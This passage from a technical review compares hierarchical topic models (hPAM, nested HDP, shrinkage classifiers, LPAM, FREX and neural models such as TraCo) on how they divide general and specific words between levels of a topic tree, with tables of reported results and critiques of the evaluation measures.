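Mimno and colleagues also fitted the version with level shares to the 20 Newsgroups postings. The words listed for the root appear to be "writes", "article", "don", "time" and "apr", most of which look like remnants of dates and of the lines that introduce quoted messages. One sub-topic, with the words "agree", "reason", "matter", "statement" and "means", is among the most used sub-topics of three largely unrelated super-topics, on Christianity, cryptography and Middle East politics. Mimno and colleagues explain that these words are coherent enough as a group to stay out of the root. The sub-topic is not among the main ones listed for the other printed super-topics,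 on Turkey and Armenia and on computer files, so these words would have fitted the computing posts poorly if they had been in the root.

Another shared sub-topic, "history", "support", "community", "house" and "involved", is harder to interpret. It appears under four of the five printed super-topics, but its words have no obvious common theme. It may just contain moderately common words that occur in discussions of politics and religion. These are selected examples, and the paper doesn't measure how many sub-topics are shared in a meaningful way.

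### Likelihood and agreement with the journals

The paper compares the models on the log likelihood of held-out abstracts and on the mutual information between a word's super-topic and the word's journal. The mutual information is zero if the super-topic doesn't help in guessing the journal, and with 11 journals it can't exceed 2.4 if the paper uses natural logarithms. For hLDA, every word in an abstract counts towards the second-level topic on the abstract's path.

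| Model | Super-topics | Sub-topics | Held-out log likelihood | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hLDA | about 10 | about 100 | −441,167 | 0.26 |
| hPAM, level shares | 10 | 20 | −442,650 | 1.23 |
| hPAM, level shares | 20 | 100 | −438,132 | 1.37 |
| hPAM, exit | 10 | 20 | −435,736 | 0.66 |
| hPAM, exit | 20 | 100 | −439,109 | 0.36 |
| Both versions, identical entries | 30 | 10 | −435,784 | 1.35 |

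Mimno and colleagues report that the exit version improved likelihood over hLDA by 1.1 per cent. Raising the topic-word prior from 0.01 to 0.1 had a larger effect, improving flat LDA by 2.5 per cent. The exit version and hLDA both used 0.1, so the comparison between them is fair. LDA apparently kept 0.01 in the main comparison, so its lower score there is weak evidence for the value of a hierarchy.

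The paper's text gives a mutual information range of 1.35 to 1.54 for the version with level shares, but its table has 1.03 to 1.37. The entries for 10 sub-topics are identical for both versions on every measure, which suggests a copying error. They fit the exit version better, because its likelihoods on the training data change by less than 45,000 between 10 and 20 sub-topics, while those of the version with level shares would jump by at least 900,000. Without these entries, the range for the version with level shares is 1.23 to 1.37, still about five times the hLDA value. The exit version ranges from 0.16 to 1.35 if these entries are its own, and it is below hLDA in seven of its 18 settings.

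One possible reason for the gap between the versions is that a word exiting at the root never reaches a super-topic. In the version with level shares, even a root word has a super-topic, which reflects the subject of its document.

Flat LDA did about as well as hPAM on mutual information with the journals, so the measure is weak evidence for the hierarchy. It does show that hLDA's second-level branches matched the journals poorly. The original pachinko model scored close to zero because its super-topics had almost no relation to the journals.

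Mimno and colleagues attribute hPAM's advantage over hLDA to its ability to mix several super-topics in a document. But the fitted prior on super-topics was small, around 0.05 for each, so most documents drew mainly on one super-topic. Sharing sub-topics between super-topics may matter more than mixing super-topics within a document.

When the model had too many topics, it assigned most words to the super-topics, and only a few sub-topics kept large numbers of words. It then behaved like flat LDA, with the super-topics as its topics. The paper counts this as robustness, since a poor setting gives a worse hierarchy but still a usable model. This behavior also means that the level at which the model places a moderately specific word can depend on how many topics the user chose.

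### A tree in which every word has its own path

*Nested Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes* (Paisley, Wang and colleagues, 2012) keeps the tree, with one parent for each topic, but lets every word take its own path through it. The paper compares a sports website's article about an injured player with a medical journal's article about a type of athletic injury. Both use words from sports and medicine, and neither subject is part of the other. With one path per document, the tree needs medicine below sports for one article and sports below medicine for the other, or else a combined topic. The same vocabulary then appears in several places, and each copy is estimated from only part of the data.

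The nested hierarchical Dirichlet process (nHDP) starts with a tree that all documents share. Each document has its own version of the tree, with the same topics but different branch probabilities. The parameter β controls how widely a document's words spread over the tree. When β is small, nearly all the words follow the same branches, and as β approaches zero, each document is limited to a single path, as in hLDA.

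For each word, the procedure starts at the root and moves to one of the top-level topics. There a switch decides whether the word comes from this topic or continues to one of its children, and this repeats further down. The probability of stopping, U, differs between topics and between documents:

P(topic i | d) = (product of the branch probabilities on the way to i) × U(i) × (product of 1 − U over the topics passed on the way)

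Suppose that in an article about an injured basketball player, 70 per cent of the words go to sports and 30 per cent to medicine. If half the words that reach medicine stop there, the general medical topic accounts for 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 of the article. If 40 per cent of the words that reach sports stop there, 90 per cent of the rest go on to basketball, and half of those stop at basketball, the basketball topic accounts for 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.19. Because each word takes its own path, the medical vocabulary doesn't have to be repeated in a topic below sports.

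In principle, this also solves the problem of "games", "players" and "points". These words could form their own top-level topic, or an article on computer games could draw them from the sports subtree. The shared topic has one parent in the nHDP, rather than two as in hPAM, and the document reaches it by moving between branches.

### The root, the stop words and the upper topics

The formula has no term for stopping at the root, so the root of the nHDP has no topic. Paisley and colleagues made an exception in one experiment, on abstracts from the *Journal of the ACM*, *Psychological Review* and PNAS. These abstracts still contained stop words, so they followed earlier work and added a root topic that all documents share. In a footnote, they describe the root of such trees as "intended to collect stop words". For the two large collections, 1.8 million *New York Times* articles and 2.7 million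 Wikipedia pages, they deleted stop words and rare words and used no root topic.

The large trees therefore can't show whether function words would rise to the top of an nHDP. The runs on abstracts could, but the paper reports only how well they predicted held-out words, in nats per word:

| Model | *Journal of the ACM* | *Psychological Review* | PNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| nHDP | −5.405 | −5.674 | −6.304 |
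| Single path, same kind of fitting method | −5.433 | −5.843 | −6.574 |
| Single path, Gibbs sampling | −5.392 | −5.783 | −6.496 |

On PNAS, the nHDP gave a typical held-out word a probability about 21 per cent higher than the Gibbs-sampled single-path model did. On the *Journal of the ACM* it did slightly worse. Paisley and colleagues conclude that the benefit grows with the size of the collection and the length of its documents. This is plausible, since a longer document is more likely to cover a second subject. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from only three collections, which also differ in subject.

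For the large collections, initialization produced part of the division between general and specific words. The algorithm grouped about 10,000 documents into 20 clusters by their word frequencies and used the average of each cluster as the starting point for a top-level topic. It then subtracted this average from every document in the cluster, set negative results to zero, rescaled the remainder and clustered again to obtain the child topics. Suppose the sports average gives "game" a frequency of 0.03 and "knicks" 0.002, and a basketball article uses them at 0.035 and 0.02. The remainders are 0.005 and 0.018, so "knicks" outweighs "game" by more than three to one. The child topics therefore started with much of their parent's vocabulary removed, though later fitting could put it back.

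The fitted *New York Times* tree suggests that it did, at least in part. In the version printed in *A Nested HDP for Hierarchical Topic Models* (2013), a workshop paper by the same authors, the top words of the top-level sports topic appear to be "game", "play", "team", "going", "think" and "season". About 20 topics lie below it, and "game" is among the top words of eight of them, including those on football, basketball and baseball. The reason is probably the same as for "learning" in the NIPS tree, since basketball articles are likely to use "game" more often than the average sports article.

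Another top-level topic appears to be "government", "officials", "foreign", "administration" and "leaders", above topics on the Middle East, the Soviet Union and East Asia. A third is probably "board", "members", "public", "yesterday" and "decision". "Yesterday" suits almost any newspaper report, but without a root topic it has to go in a topic about some subject. Words are also still duplicated across branches. For example, "nuclear" is a top word of four topics, on subjects from arms treaties to weapons inspections. The freedom to use topics from elsewhere in the tree therefore doesn't guarantee that each word is prominent in only one topic.

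Articles in the *New York Times* test set used about 12 topics on average, while a single path through this tree would allow only three. The nHDP also predicted unseen words better than flat LDA on both collections. Paisley and colleagues removed stop words from both collections but don't explain why the Wikipedia topics still contain many more function words than the newspaper topics. Without a root topic, any remaining function words could only go to the subject topics, as in a flat model.

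The prior on the switches was weak, so documents could differ greatly. It was worth one imaginary word per topic in each document, with an average stopping probability of one third, which slightly favours the lower levels. By direct calculation, it implies that in about 31 per cent of documents fewer than 5 per cent of the words reaching a given topic stop there. Such documents limit the exchange between parent and child, and they are more common under this prior than under hLDA's level prior. Newspaper articles may not include many of them, since few sports reports avoid general sports words altogether.

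Paisley and colleagues varied this prior on Wikipedia and found that the tree shifted only slightly, in the expected direction. They kept the prior's total weight at one imaginary word, so they didn't test a prior as strong as the one in the hLDA journal runs. Varying the topic-word prior also made little difference, which they attribute to the size of the collection. The switches can't benefit from that size in the same way, because each document has its own switches, which are estimated only from that document's words.

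## Trees drawn by people: dividing words in a fixed subject taxonomy

The models described so far had to find their topics, and most also had to find the tree or each document's place in it. Libraries, news agencies and web directories have documents that people have already filed in hand-made subject trees. With such a collection, a model only has to divide the vocabulary among the categories.

### Borrowing word counts from the ancestors

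*Improving Text Classification by Shrinkage in a Hierarchy of Classes* (McCallum, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 1998) used such a tree to improve a naive Bayes text classifier. Naive Bayes uses labelled documents to estimate the probability of every word in every class. It then assigns a new document to the most probable class, given the document's words and how common each class is. In a class with few documents, the word estimates are poor, especially for rare words. The parent class has more documents, so its estimates are more reliable but less specific.

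Shrinkage, an established statistical technique, combines the two. For a class c at the bottom of a three-level tree, the new estimate is

P(w | c) = λ₁ · P(w | leaf) + λ₂ · P(w | parent) + λ₃ · P(w | root) + λ₄ / V

The first three probabilities are plain word frequencies in the labelled documents. The last term gives each of the V words in the vocabulary the same probability, so no word has zero probability. The four weights add up to one, and each leaf class has its own set. The method leaves the leaf's documents out of the parent's frequencies and the parent's documents out of the root's, so each document counts only once along a path.

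This looks like hLDA's path formula, but the weights belong to a class instead of a document, and the word distributions are fixed in advance. The parent is an average over the documents below it, as in clustering.

To fit the weights, the algorithm starts with equal values and repeats two steps on held-out documents. It calculates what share of each word's probability comes from each of the four terms, then sets each weight to the average share of its term. The likelihood has a single maximum, so the starting values don't matter, and the weights usually settle within a dozen or so rounds. McCallum and Nigam note in *Text Classification by Bootstrapping with Keywords, EM and Shrinkage* that without held-out data all the weight would go to the leaves, because a leaf's frequencies fit its own documents better than any mixture could. To avoid wasting data, the 1998 method holds out each document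 in turn and removes its words from the frequencies.

The table shows some of the fitted weights for a tree of 15 newsgroups. The document counts are totals for the whole tree.

| Newsgroup | Training documents | Leaf | Parent | Root | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talk.politics.guns | 235 | 0.368 | 0.092 | 0.017 | 0.522 |
| talk.politics.guns | 7,497 | 0.801 | 0.089 | 0.048 | 0.061 |
| talk.politics.misc | 235 | 0.197 | 0.213 | 0.026 | 0.564 |
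| talk.politics.misc | 7,497 | 0.762 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| alt.atheism | 235 | 0.235 | 0.158 | 0.022 | 0.585 |
| alt.atheism | 7,497 | 0.766 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.018 |

McCallum and colleagues point out that classes rely more on their parents when data are scarce, and that general classes such as talk.politics.misc do so more than specific ones. The first point holds for the parent's weight relative to the leaf's, which is higher with scarce data in all six classes the paper lists. But the parent's absolute weight for alt.atheism is slightly lower with 235 documents than with 7,497, and most of the weight the leaf loses goes to the uniform term.

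The weights also determine how much of a word's probability comes from each level. Suppose "believe" makes up 0.4 per cent of the words in alt.atheism, 0.3 per cent in the other religious groups and 0.1 per cent elsewhere. With the weights from 7,497 documents, the leaf supplies 84 per cent of the word's probability in alt.atheism and the parent 14 per cent. With the weights from 235 documents, the figures are 65 and 33 per cent. The word's frequencies are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the amount of training data.

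A word that all groups used at the same rate would get 78 per cent of its probability from the leaf, under the weights from 7,497 documents. In hLDA such a word would tend to go to the root. Here every leaf keeps its own copy, and the ancestors mainly correct for small samples. (The researchers had also removed stop words.)

The largest gain was on 6,440 company web pages in 71 industry classes, where accuracy rose from 66 per cent for the best flat classifier to 76 per cent, cutting errors by 29 per cent. On 264 classes from Yahoo's science directory, accuracy rose from 36.4 to 39.5 per cent. Accuracy on classes with 50 documents or fewer rose from 29 to 37 per cent, but it didn't improve on classes with more than 100 documents.

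Part of the gain over a flat classifier doesn't depend on the subject groups people drew. In early experiments, McCallum and colleagues put every class directly below the root, and this beat the flat classifier, though the real tree did better. Even a scrambled tree beat the flat classifier, because the fitting put little weight on the false parents.

McCallum and Nigam used shrinkage on about 30,000 computer-science papers, with a tree of 70 leaf topics that took about an hour to draw. Their published word lists for this tree come from a version that also redistributes words between the levels of a path, so the word distributions are no longer fixed. "University" is among the top five words for the root, artificial intelligence and machine learning, which are all on one path. The text of each paper included the authors' institutions, so the word is probably common throughout the collection,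 but the redistribution didn't move it entirely to the root.

### Adding ancestors to a document's labels

In *Topic Models for Taxonomies*, Bakalov, McCallum and colleagues (2012) wanted keywords for every category in a classification scheme, because a category's name is often too vague for someone filing a paper. In their models, each category is a topic, and a document's words can come only from its labelled categories and their ancestors. For example, words in an abstract labelled "Database Applications" can come from that topic or its ancestors, "Database Management", "Information Systems" and the root.

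They tested two versions. Labelled pachinko allocation (LPAM) works like the exit version of hPAM, but uses only the document's allowed topics. LPAM-List draws each word directly from any one of those topics. The comparison model, Labeled LDA, allows a document only its labelled topics, not their ancestors.

The LPAM prior gives equal weight to stopping and to each allowed child. For a document with a single label at the fourth level, the expected shares are 1/2 for the root, 1/4 for the second level and 1/8 for each of the two lower levels. Under LPAM-List, the expected share is 1/4 for each level. LPAM's expected share for the root matches that in the hLDA journal runs, but its prior at the root has the weight of only two imaginary words in this case, compared with 100 in those runs, so the text can easily override it.

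| | ACM abstracts | *New York Times* articles |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 20,527 | 15,493 |
| Categories in the tree | 268 | 580 |
| Depth of the tree | 4 | 6 |
| Labels per document | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| Allowed topics per document | 8.2 | 8.9 |
| Words per document, without stop words | 73 | 215 |

The ACM, a computing association, has its own classification of computing. Bakalov and colleagues used only the first 300 words of each newspaper article.

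On the ACM abstracts, Labeled LDA has "paper" and "based", which the standard stop-word list had missed, among the ten most probable words for "Database Applications". With either of the new models, both words disappear from that list and become the top two words at the root. Bakalov and colleagues attribute this to the large number of documents that use the higher categories, which has the same effect in hLDA.

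The move is partial, because "paper" and "based" are also among the top ten words of "Information Systems", one level below the root. "Data" is in the top ten at all four levels in both models. In LPAM, "time" and "analysis" are top words of both the root and "Database Applications". The lower topics probably account for additional uses of these words, as with "learning" in the NIPS tree.

Bakalov and colleagues measured fit by the average negative log probability of a held-out word, where lower is better. On the ACM abstracts, LPAM did best and Labeled LDA worst, whatever share of the data they used for training. On the newspaper articles, both new models beat Labeled LDA again, but by less, and LPAM did slightly worse than LPAM-List. The smaller gain makes sense because 98 per cent of the articles were already labelled with both a topic and one of its ancestors.

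It is unclear how much of the gain depends on the whole tree. The new models gave each ACM abstract about eight topics on average, while Labeled LDA gave it about three. The paper doesn't test a version of Labeled LDA with one extra topic shared by all documents, which would have shown how much the root contributes by itself.

In a user study, 15 computer-science students each classified four abstracts on subjects they didn't know well. They then saw the LPAM-List keywords and could change their answers. Of 43 changes, 36 were improvements, including 21 deletions of wrong labels. All but one student found the keywords helpful. But no control group reconsidered its answers without keywords, so some corrections may have come from the second reading. The study also didn't compare these keywords with those from Labeled LDA, so it can't show whether moving general words upwards made the lists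 more useful.

### Scoring words by frequency and exclusivity

General words can also stay in the specific topics if the list of keywords ranks them lower. Bischof and Airoldi (2012), in *Summarizing topical content with word frequency and exclusivity*, do this with a model called hierarchical Poisson convolution. Every category in a known tree has a rate for every word, and the log of a child's rate varies around the log of its parent's:

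log β(w, child) ~ Normal(log β(w, parent), τ²(w, parent))

The variance τ² is specific to each word and parent. The larger it is, the more the children's rates for that word can differ from the parent's rate and from one another. A word's count in a document follows a Poisson distribution. Its mean is the document's relative length multiplied by a weighted average of the word's rates in the categories the document is labelled with.

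Bischof and Airoldi fitted the model to 806,791 Reuters news stories from 1996 and 1997, which the agency's staff had filed under 102 categories. Reuters automatically added all the ancestors of each category, and Bischof and Airoldi removed these added labels. They explain in *A Poisson convolution model for characterizing topical content* (2012), a longer treatment of the model, that the added labels would hide the difference between a story deliberately filed under a general category and one filed under a specific category below it.

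After this change, a story whose only label is "metals trading" draws all its words from that topic, including "said". The parent topic influences "metals trading" only by pulling its word rates towards the parent's. The model still has to divide words between categories when a story has several labels, as 32 per cent of the stories do.

To find the words that best describe a topic, Bischof and Airoldi calculate each word's exclusivity, which is its rate in the topic divided by the sum of its rates in the topic and its siblings. They then rank the vocabulary by exclusivity and by frequency within the topic. If E and F are the fractions of the vocabulary that a word equals or exceeds on the two measures, its score, called FREX, is

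FREX = 1 / (0.5/E + 0.5/F)

This is the harmonic mean of E and F, which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would be.

"Metals trading" has two siblings, on agricultural commodities and energy. In the table below, the rates per 1,000 words and the values of E are invented. The values of F follow from the paper's frequency list for metals trading, where "said" is first, "price" third and "copper" fourth in a vocabulary of 10,421 word stems.

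| Word | Metals | Agricultural | Energy | Exclusivity | E | F | FREX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| said | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1.0000 | 0.67 |
| price | 8 | 9 | 7 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.9998 | 0.67 |
| copper | 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.9997 | 0.999 |

An ordinary average would give "said" a score of 0.75. With the harmonic mean, any word in the top third on both measures ranks above it. "Said" and "price" get the same score, although "said" is common in all kinds of news and "price" mainly in business news. Comparing siblings can show that a word isn't specific to metals, but not which ancestor it belongs to. That would require repeating the comparison higher up the tree, for example between "markets" and "government/social".

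In the fitted model, the words with the highest FREX scores for metals trading are "copper", "aluminium", "metal" and "gold". For the environment category, the list of most frequent words begins with "said" and "would", while the FREX list begins with "greenpeac" (the stem of "Greenpeace") and "environment". Stop words are often among the most frequent words in a topic, but very few are among the most exclusive. Rare words are seldom among the most exclusive either, because there is little evidence about their rates in a topic. The model therefore keeps those rates close to the parent's, which leaves their exclusivity near one-third, the value for a word used equally in three sibling topics.

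The longer paper also tests how well the model labels new stories. Precision is the share of assigned labels that are correct, and recall is the share of correct labels that the model assigns. The table gives both, calculated over all documents, for this model, Labeled LDA and a support vector machine (a standard classifier).

| Model | Reuters precision | Reuters recall | *New York Times* precision | *New York Times* recall |
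|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.711 | 0.706 | 0.822 | 0.785 |
| Labeled LDA | 0.487 | 0.543 | 0.670 | 0.714 |
| Hierarchical Poisson convolution | 0.695 | 0.589 | 0.891 | 0.846 |

The model beat Labeled LDA on both collections and beat the support vector machine on one. These scores measure the whole model, so they don't show that FREX picks better keywords.

In a more direct test of the keywords, paid online workers had to find the word that didn't belong in a short list. They found it 70 to 80 per cent of the time with FREX lists from a simpler form of the model, compared with 40 to 50 per cent for LDA's most frequent words. Ranking the LDA words by FREX made little difference with 50 or 100 topics, so the model's estimates matter as well as the score. But the simpler model had no tree or labels, and Airoldi and Bischof removed stop words and proper nouns beforehand.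 The experiment therefore supports using FREX for flat topics but gives little evidence about general words in a taxonomy.

### Documents have labels, but single words don't

Labels remove some of the uncertainty in hLDA. The number of categories no longer depends on η, and the sampler can't put a document on the wrong path. But in the two-branch tree worked by hand, every document's branch was already known, and many ways of dividing the words between root and child still gave the same word frequencies.

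Documents labelled only with a general category are more informative, because their words can't come from its children. In the hand-worked example, a document labelled with the root alone would reveal the root topic directly. But all four splits in that example have the same root topic, so such a document can't show how much of the root's vocabulary the child repeats.

Documents filed only under a general category are also scarce. Bakalov and colleagues discarded the 4 per cent of ACM papers filed under "General", a label for papers relevant to most of a subtree. In the Reuters collection, only 894 stories have the label "markets" without any of the categories below it, compared with 12,136 stories for metals trading alone. Of those 894, 81 per cent also have a label from another main branch.

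Each model's assumptions determine the remaining choice of split. Under Bischof and Airoldi's rule, a metals story draws nothing from "markets", which corresponds to an empty root and a child that holds a full copy of the document's vocabulary. LPAM allows any split along the path, and its priors determine the split when several fit equally well. Shrinkage fixes the word distributions and sets the weights to best predict held-out text, so the split changes with sample size.

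McCallum and Nigam note that if every word in the training data were labeled with the ancestor that generated it, estimating the weights would only require counting. But people label only whole documents. Similarly, the first-letter labels used to test SAEs give a token's first letter but don't indicate which latent should represent it.

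## Neural topic trees: words repeated in parent and child

Gibbs samplers like the ones for hLDA become slow on very large collections, and since about 2020 many researchers have trained neural networks to find topic trees instead. Like an SAE, such a network has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a document's word counts into topic proportions, and the decoder turns the proportions back into word probabilities. Training adjusts both, along with the topics, to give the document's actual words a high probability.

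Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Affinity, Rationality, and Diversity of Hierarchical Topic Modeling*, argue that these trees often fail to separate general from specific topics. In their example, from a model called HyperMiner trained on NeurIPS papers, a parent topic and its two children share four of their top five words ("image", "images", "object" and "segmentation"). The fifth word is "training" for the parent and "visual" and "scene" for the children, so the children are no more specific than the parent. They propose a model called TraCo, whose decoder discourages each level of the tree from repeating words from adjacent levels.

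### Which topics produce the words

In HyperMiner and the similar model SawETM, only the lowest-level topics produce words, and each higher topic is a weighted sum of the lower topics linked to it. A parent of several topics on image segmentation will therefore have "image" and "segmentation" among its top words, just as the clustering parent in the dog and fish corpus contained every word of its children. In four other models, nTSNTM, HNTM, DCETM and NGHTM, topics at all levels produce the words together, as they do along a path in hLDA.

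Wu and colleagues suspect that both designs cause repetition. For HyperMiner and SawETM, the repetition follows directly from how the models calculate a parent. The explanation is less convincing for the other four, because hLDA also adds up the contributions of several levels, yet its parents and children share few top words.

In TraCo, each level reconstructs the whole document separately. The trees in the paper have 10 topics at the top level, 50 in the middle and 200 at the bottom, and a document's share of a parent is roughly the sum of its shares of that parent's children. Every level has to account for each occurrence of "network", whereas a path model would assign it to a single level. Without a further constraint, reconstruction would therefore favor the same frequent words at all three levels.

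The constraint is a bias, b, added to every word's score:

p(w | d, level ℓ) = softmax( Σₖ θ(d, k) · β(k, w) + λ · b(ℓ, w) )

The sum runs over the topics k at level ℓ. The softmax raises e to the power of each word's score and divides by the total, so the results add up to one. β(k, w) is a strength rather than a probability, and for each word the strengths of all the topics at one level add up to one. To calculate the bias, TraCo takes the 20 strongest words of every topic at the levels directly above and below and adds up each word's strengths there. For words outside those lists, training sets the bias freely. The weight λ is 5.

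Suppose "network" is a top word of one middle topic, with a strength of 0.9. At the top level, the bias adds 4.5 to the word's score, which multiplies its odds by about 90. Under the printed formula, the top-level topics can add at most 1, which multiplies the odds by at most 2.7. Training can therefore leave the word's strength spread evenly over the ten top-level topics, so the word won't be near the top of any of their lists.

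The bias discourages repetition but does not prevent it, because it is the same for every document. Papers on neural networks use "network" more than other papers do, so a top-level topic that featured the word would still improve the predictions for them. In this respect the bias works like the fixed background in SAGE, except that it comes from the neighbouring levels, whose top words change during training. It also ignores the branches of the tree, so every middle topic gets the same bias regardless of its parent. That bias covers up to 4,200 words, 20 from each of the 210 topics above and below.

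### How a child gets its parent

All the neural models in the paper's comparison must link topics at neighbouring levels. Most of them represent each topic as a point in a space and link children to parents by how close their points are. A child can then have weak links to many parents, or many children can cluster around a few parents.

TraCo treats the links as a transport problem. Each of the 50 middle topics carries a weight of 1/50, and each top-level topic has to receive a set amount. A parent due to receive 0.1, for instance, gets the weight of five children. The algorithm looks for the plan, φ, that moves the weights at the lowest total cost, where the cost C of a link is the squared distance between the two points. The best plan sends nearly all of a child's weight to one parent. The full training loss is

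20 · ½ Σ C · φ + average over documents of [ −⅓ Σ x(d, w) · ln p(w | d, ℓ) + KL ]

The first sum covers all links between neighbouring levels, and minimizing it pulls each child towards its parent. The second sum covers all words and all three levels, where x(d, w) is the count of word w in document d. The KL term keeps the topic proportions close to their prior.

### How much the earlier models repeated

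Wu and colleagues compared TraCo with seven earlier models on five collections: NeurIPS papers, computational linguistics papers from the ACL archive, *New York Times* articles, Wikipedia articles and 20 Newsgroups postings. They removed stop words first and averaged every score over five runs.

Parent-child coherence measures whether the top words of a parent and its child tend to occur together. It uses a version of pointwise mutual information that runs from −1, for words that never occur together, to 1, for words that always do, with 0 for chance. Parent-child difference measures how few top words the two topics share, and it has two versions. *vMF Sentence LDA* (2026) uses the proportion of unique words among all the top words, which can be read as counting each repeated word once, so two identical lists score 0.5. *Modeling Document and Section Hierarchies in Embedding Space* (2026)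 counts only the words that no other topic uses, so identical lists score 0. One score in the TraCo paper is 0.471, which is below the first version's minimum of 0.5 for two lists, so Wu and colleagues presumably use the second.

The table averages the paper's scores over the five collections. The last two columns show the difference measure for a parent and topics that aren't its children, and for siblings.

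| Model | Topics that produce the words | Parent-child coherence | Parent-child difference | Parent and non-child difference | Sibling difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nTSNTM | all levels together | −0.23 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| HNTM | all levels together | −0.19 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| DCETM | all levels together | −0.27 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| NGHTM | all levels together | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
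| SawETM | lowest level | −0.19 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| HyperMiner | lowest level | −0.17 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| ProGBN | higher levels use documents with added related words | −0.03 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| TraCo | each level separately | 0.07 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

HNTM and SawETM have identical coherence scores on both Wikipedia and 20 Newsgroups. This suggests a copying error, so the average for one of them is probably wrong.

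The seven earlier models have an average difference score of 0.74. Under the stricter count, a parent and child share 26 per cent of their top words, or about four in a list of 15, the default length in topmost, a software toolkit that includes TraCo. The segmentation example, with four shared words out of five, is therefore far from typical. Only one of the 35 scores, for DCETM on Wikipedia, corresponds to a parent and child sharing more than half their words.

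The models also differ in where words repeat. On the NeurIPS papers, a HyperMiner parent shares 23 per cent of its top words with a child and only 1 per cent with a topic that isn't its child, as it should if a parent sums up its children. An nTSNTM parent shares 40 per cent with its child and 43 per cent with other topics. Its topics resemble each other throughout the tree, which is a fault whether or not a parent is meant to sum up its children.

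In the workshop paper *Hierarchical Topic Evaluation*, Nagda, James and colleagues (2021) had already reported similar topics in the two lowest layers of SawETM and of the tree model TSNTM, both trained on Reuters news. They scored each branch by multiplying the coherence of the parent's and child's words by how varied those words are. hLDA, the older statistical model, scored higher than SawETM on all four of their collections, for example 0.531 against 0.389 on *New York Times* articles. It also beat TSNTM on three of the four, though by less than 0.01 on two of those. Their results show that neural training doesn't by itself give a better tree than hLDA.

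### What TraCo changed

The paper's examples for HyperMiner and TraCo cover different subjects, so they don't show how the two models treat the same topic. In the TraCo tree for the NeurIPS papers, a general topic has the top words "neural", "network", "layers", "layer" and "architectures". Below it is a topic with "deep", "convolutional", "training", "cnns" and "cnn", and below that one with "highway", "sermanet", "resnet", "convnet" and "kaiming". No word appears in more than one of the three topics. The lowest topic is specific, but "sermanet" and "kaiming" are researchers' names, probably from citations, and a reader would need to know the field to interpret it.

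Wu and colleagues also trained TraCo without its new decoder. The average difference score fell from 0.94 to 0.76, close to the average of the earlier models, and coherence fell on every collection. This is good evidence that the decoder reduces repetition. They don't say which decoder replaced it, so we can't separate the effect of the bias from that of reconstructing the document at each level.

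Although the transport term pulls a child towards its parent, it made their words more alike on only one of the collections Wu and colleagues tested. When they removed it, the difference score rose only slightly on 20 Newsgroups, from 0.895 to 0.900, and fell on Wikipedia from 0.947 to 0.665.

NGHTM scored 0.88 on parent-child difference even though it has no special means of separating levels. That is about two shared words in lists of 15, compared with one for TraCo. TraCo's lead is much larger for siblings, where it scored 0.95 and NGHTM scored 0.52.

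### What the difference score assumes

A high difference score is desirable only in trees like hLDA's, whose internal topics "are not summaries of their children", according to Blei and colleagues. When a parent topic is a mixture of its children, as in *Scalable and Robust Construction of Topical Hierarchies* (2014), it should share words with them.

In the dog and fish corpus, the path and clustering trees fit the dog documents equally well but have very different difference scores. In the path model, the root and the dog topic share no words, so the score is 1. In the clustering tree, the parent contains all six words and the dog cluster contains four of them. Only "fin" and "gill" occur in just one of the two lists, so the score is 2/10, or 0.2.

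Even in a path model, a parent and child topic can reasonably share a word, as the sports topics in Paisley and colleagues' *New York Times* tree probably do with "game". Each such repetition would lower the difference score. The trees that Wu and colleagues chose to display also contain repetitions that most readers would accept. Their topic on songs has "albums" and "band" among its top five words. "Albums" is also a top word of a more specific topic on record charts, and "band" is a top word of one on Dylan, Elvis and the Beatles. The general topic on covid and a topic on lockdowns below it both include "coronavirus".

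The score also doesn't account for meaning. "Song" and "songs" count as different words, so a child that only changed its parent's nouns from singular to plural would score 1. So would a child with randomly chosen words, which is why the paper also reports coherence. TraCo has the highest average coherence, but at 0.07 it is close to the value for words that occur together by chance, and on the *New York Times* articles it is slightly negative. Rare words such as "sermanet" may be part of the reason. The words that best distinguish a child from its parent are often too rare to occur with many of the parent's words, so choosing them can lower coherence.

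### Evaluation and new models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still don't agree on how to score a topic tree. *HARIN* (2025) proposes a new measure on the grounds that ordinary coherence can't reflect a hierarchy. *CobwebTM* (2026) compares its trees with TraCo's on the coherence of single topics, the coherence of parent and child, and the difference between siblings. None of these three measures penalizes a word for occurring in both parent and child. This suits the comparison, which also includes a hierarchical version of BERTopic. That method groups documents using a language model's representations of them and then merges the resulting topics, so parents share words with their children.

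*Bridging the Evaluation Gap* (2025) uses language models to rate how repetitive topics are. Researchers could also use one to judge whether a child topic is more specific than its parent, which counting shared words can't establish.

Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Semantic Expansion via Label Guided Neural Topic Modeling*, handle general words differently. Their model has one topic for every label in a subject scheme, such as the fields and narrower areas of the Web of Science abstracts. Like TraCo, it reconstructs each document separately at every level, but it mixes in a fixed background distribution:

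p(w | d, level ℓ) = (1 − λ) · Σₖ θ(d, k) · β(k, w) + λ · background(w)

For the label "biochemistry", the top words in Labeled LDA are "cell", "study", "use", "human" and "result". In the new model they are "gene", "metabolic", "cell", "mutation" and "dna". The models differ in other ways too, but the new one can assign "study" and "result" to its background instead of to the label.

A background of this kind does little to stop "image" from appearing in both a parent and a child about segmentation, because most of the collection doesn't use the word. The model has no term that penalizes such repetition. It links levels by comparing how much of each document belongs to a field with how much belongs to the areas within that field, so a field and its areas can share words. Zheng and colleagues still report the difference score that Wu and colleagues used, and their model doesn't always get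 the best score.

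## Feature absorption in sparse autoencoders: a specific latent takes over from a general one

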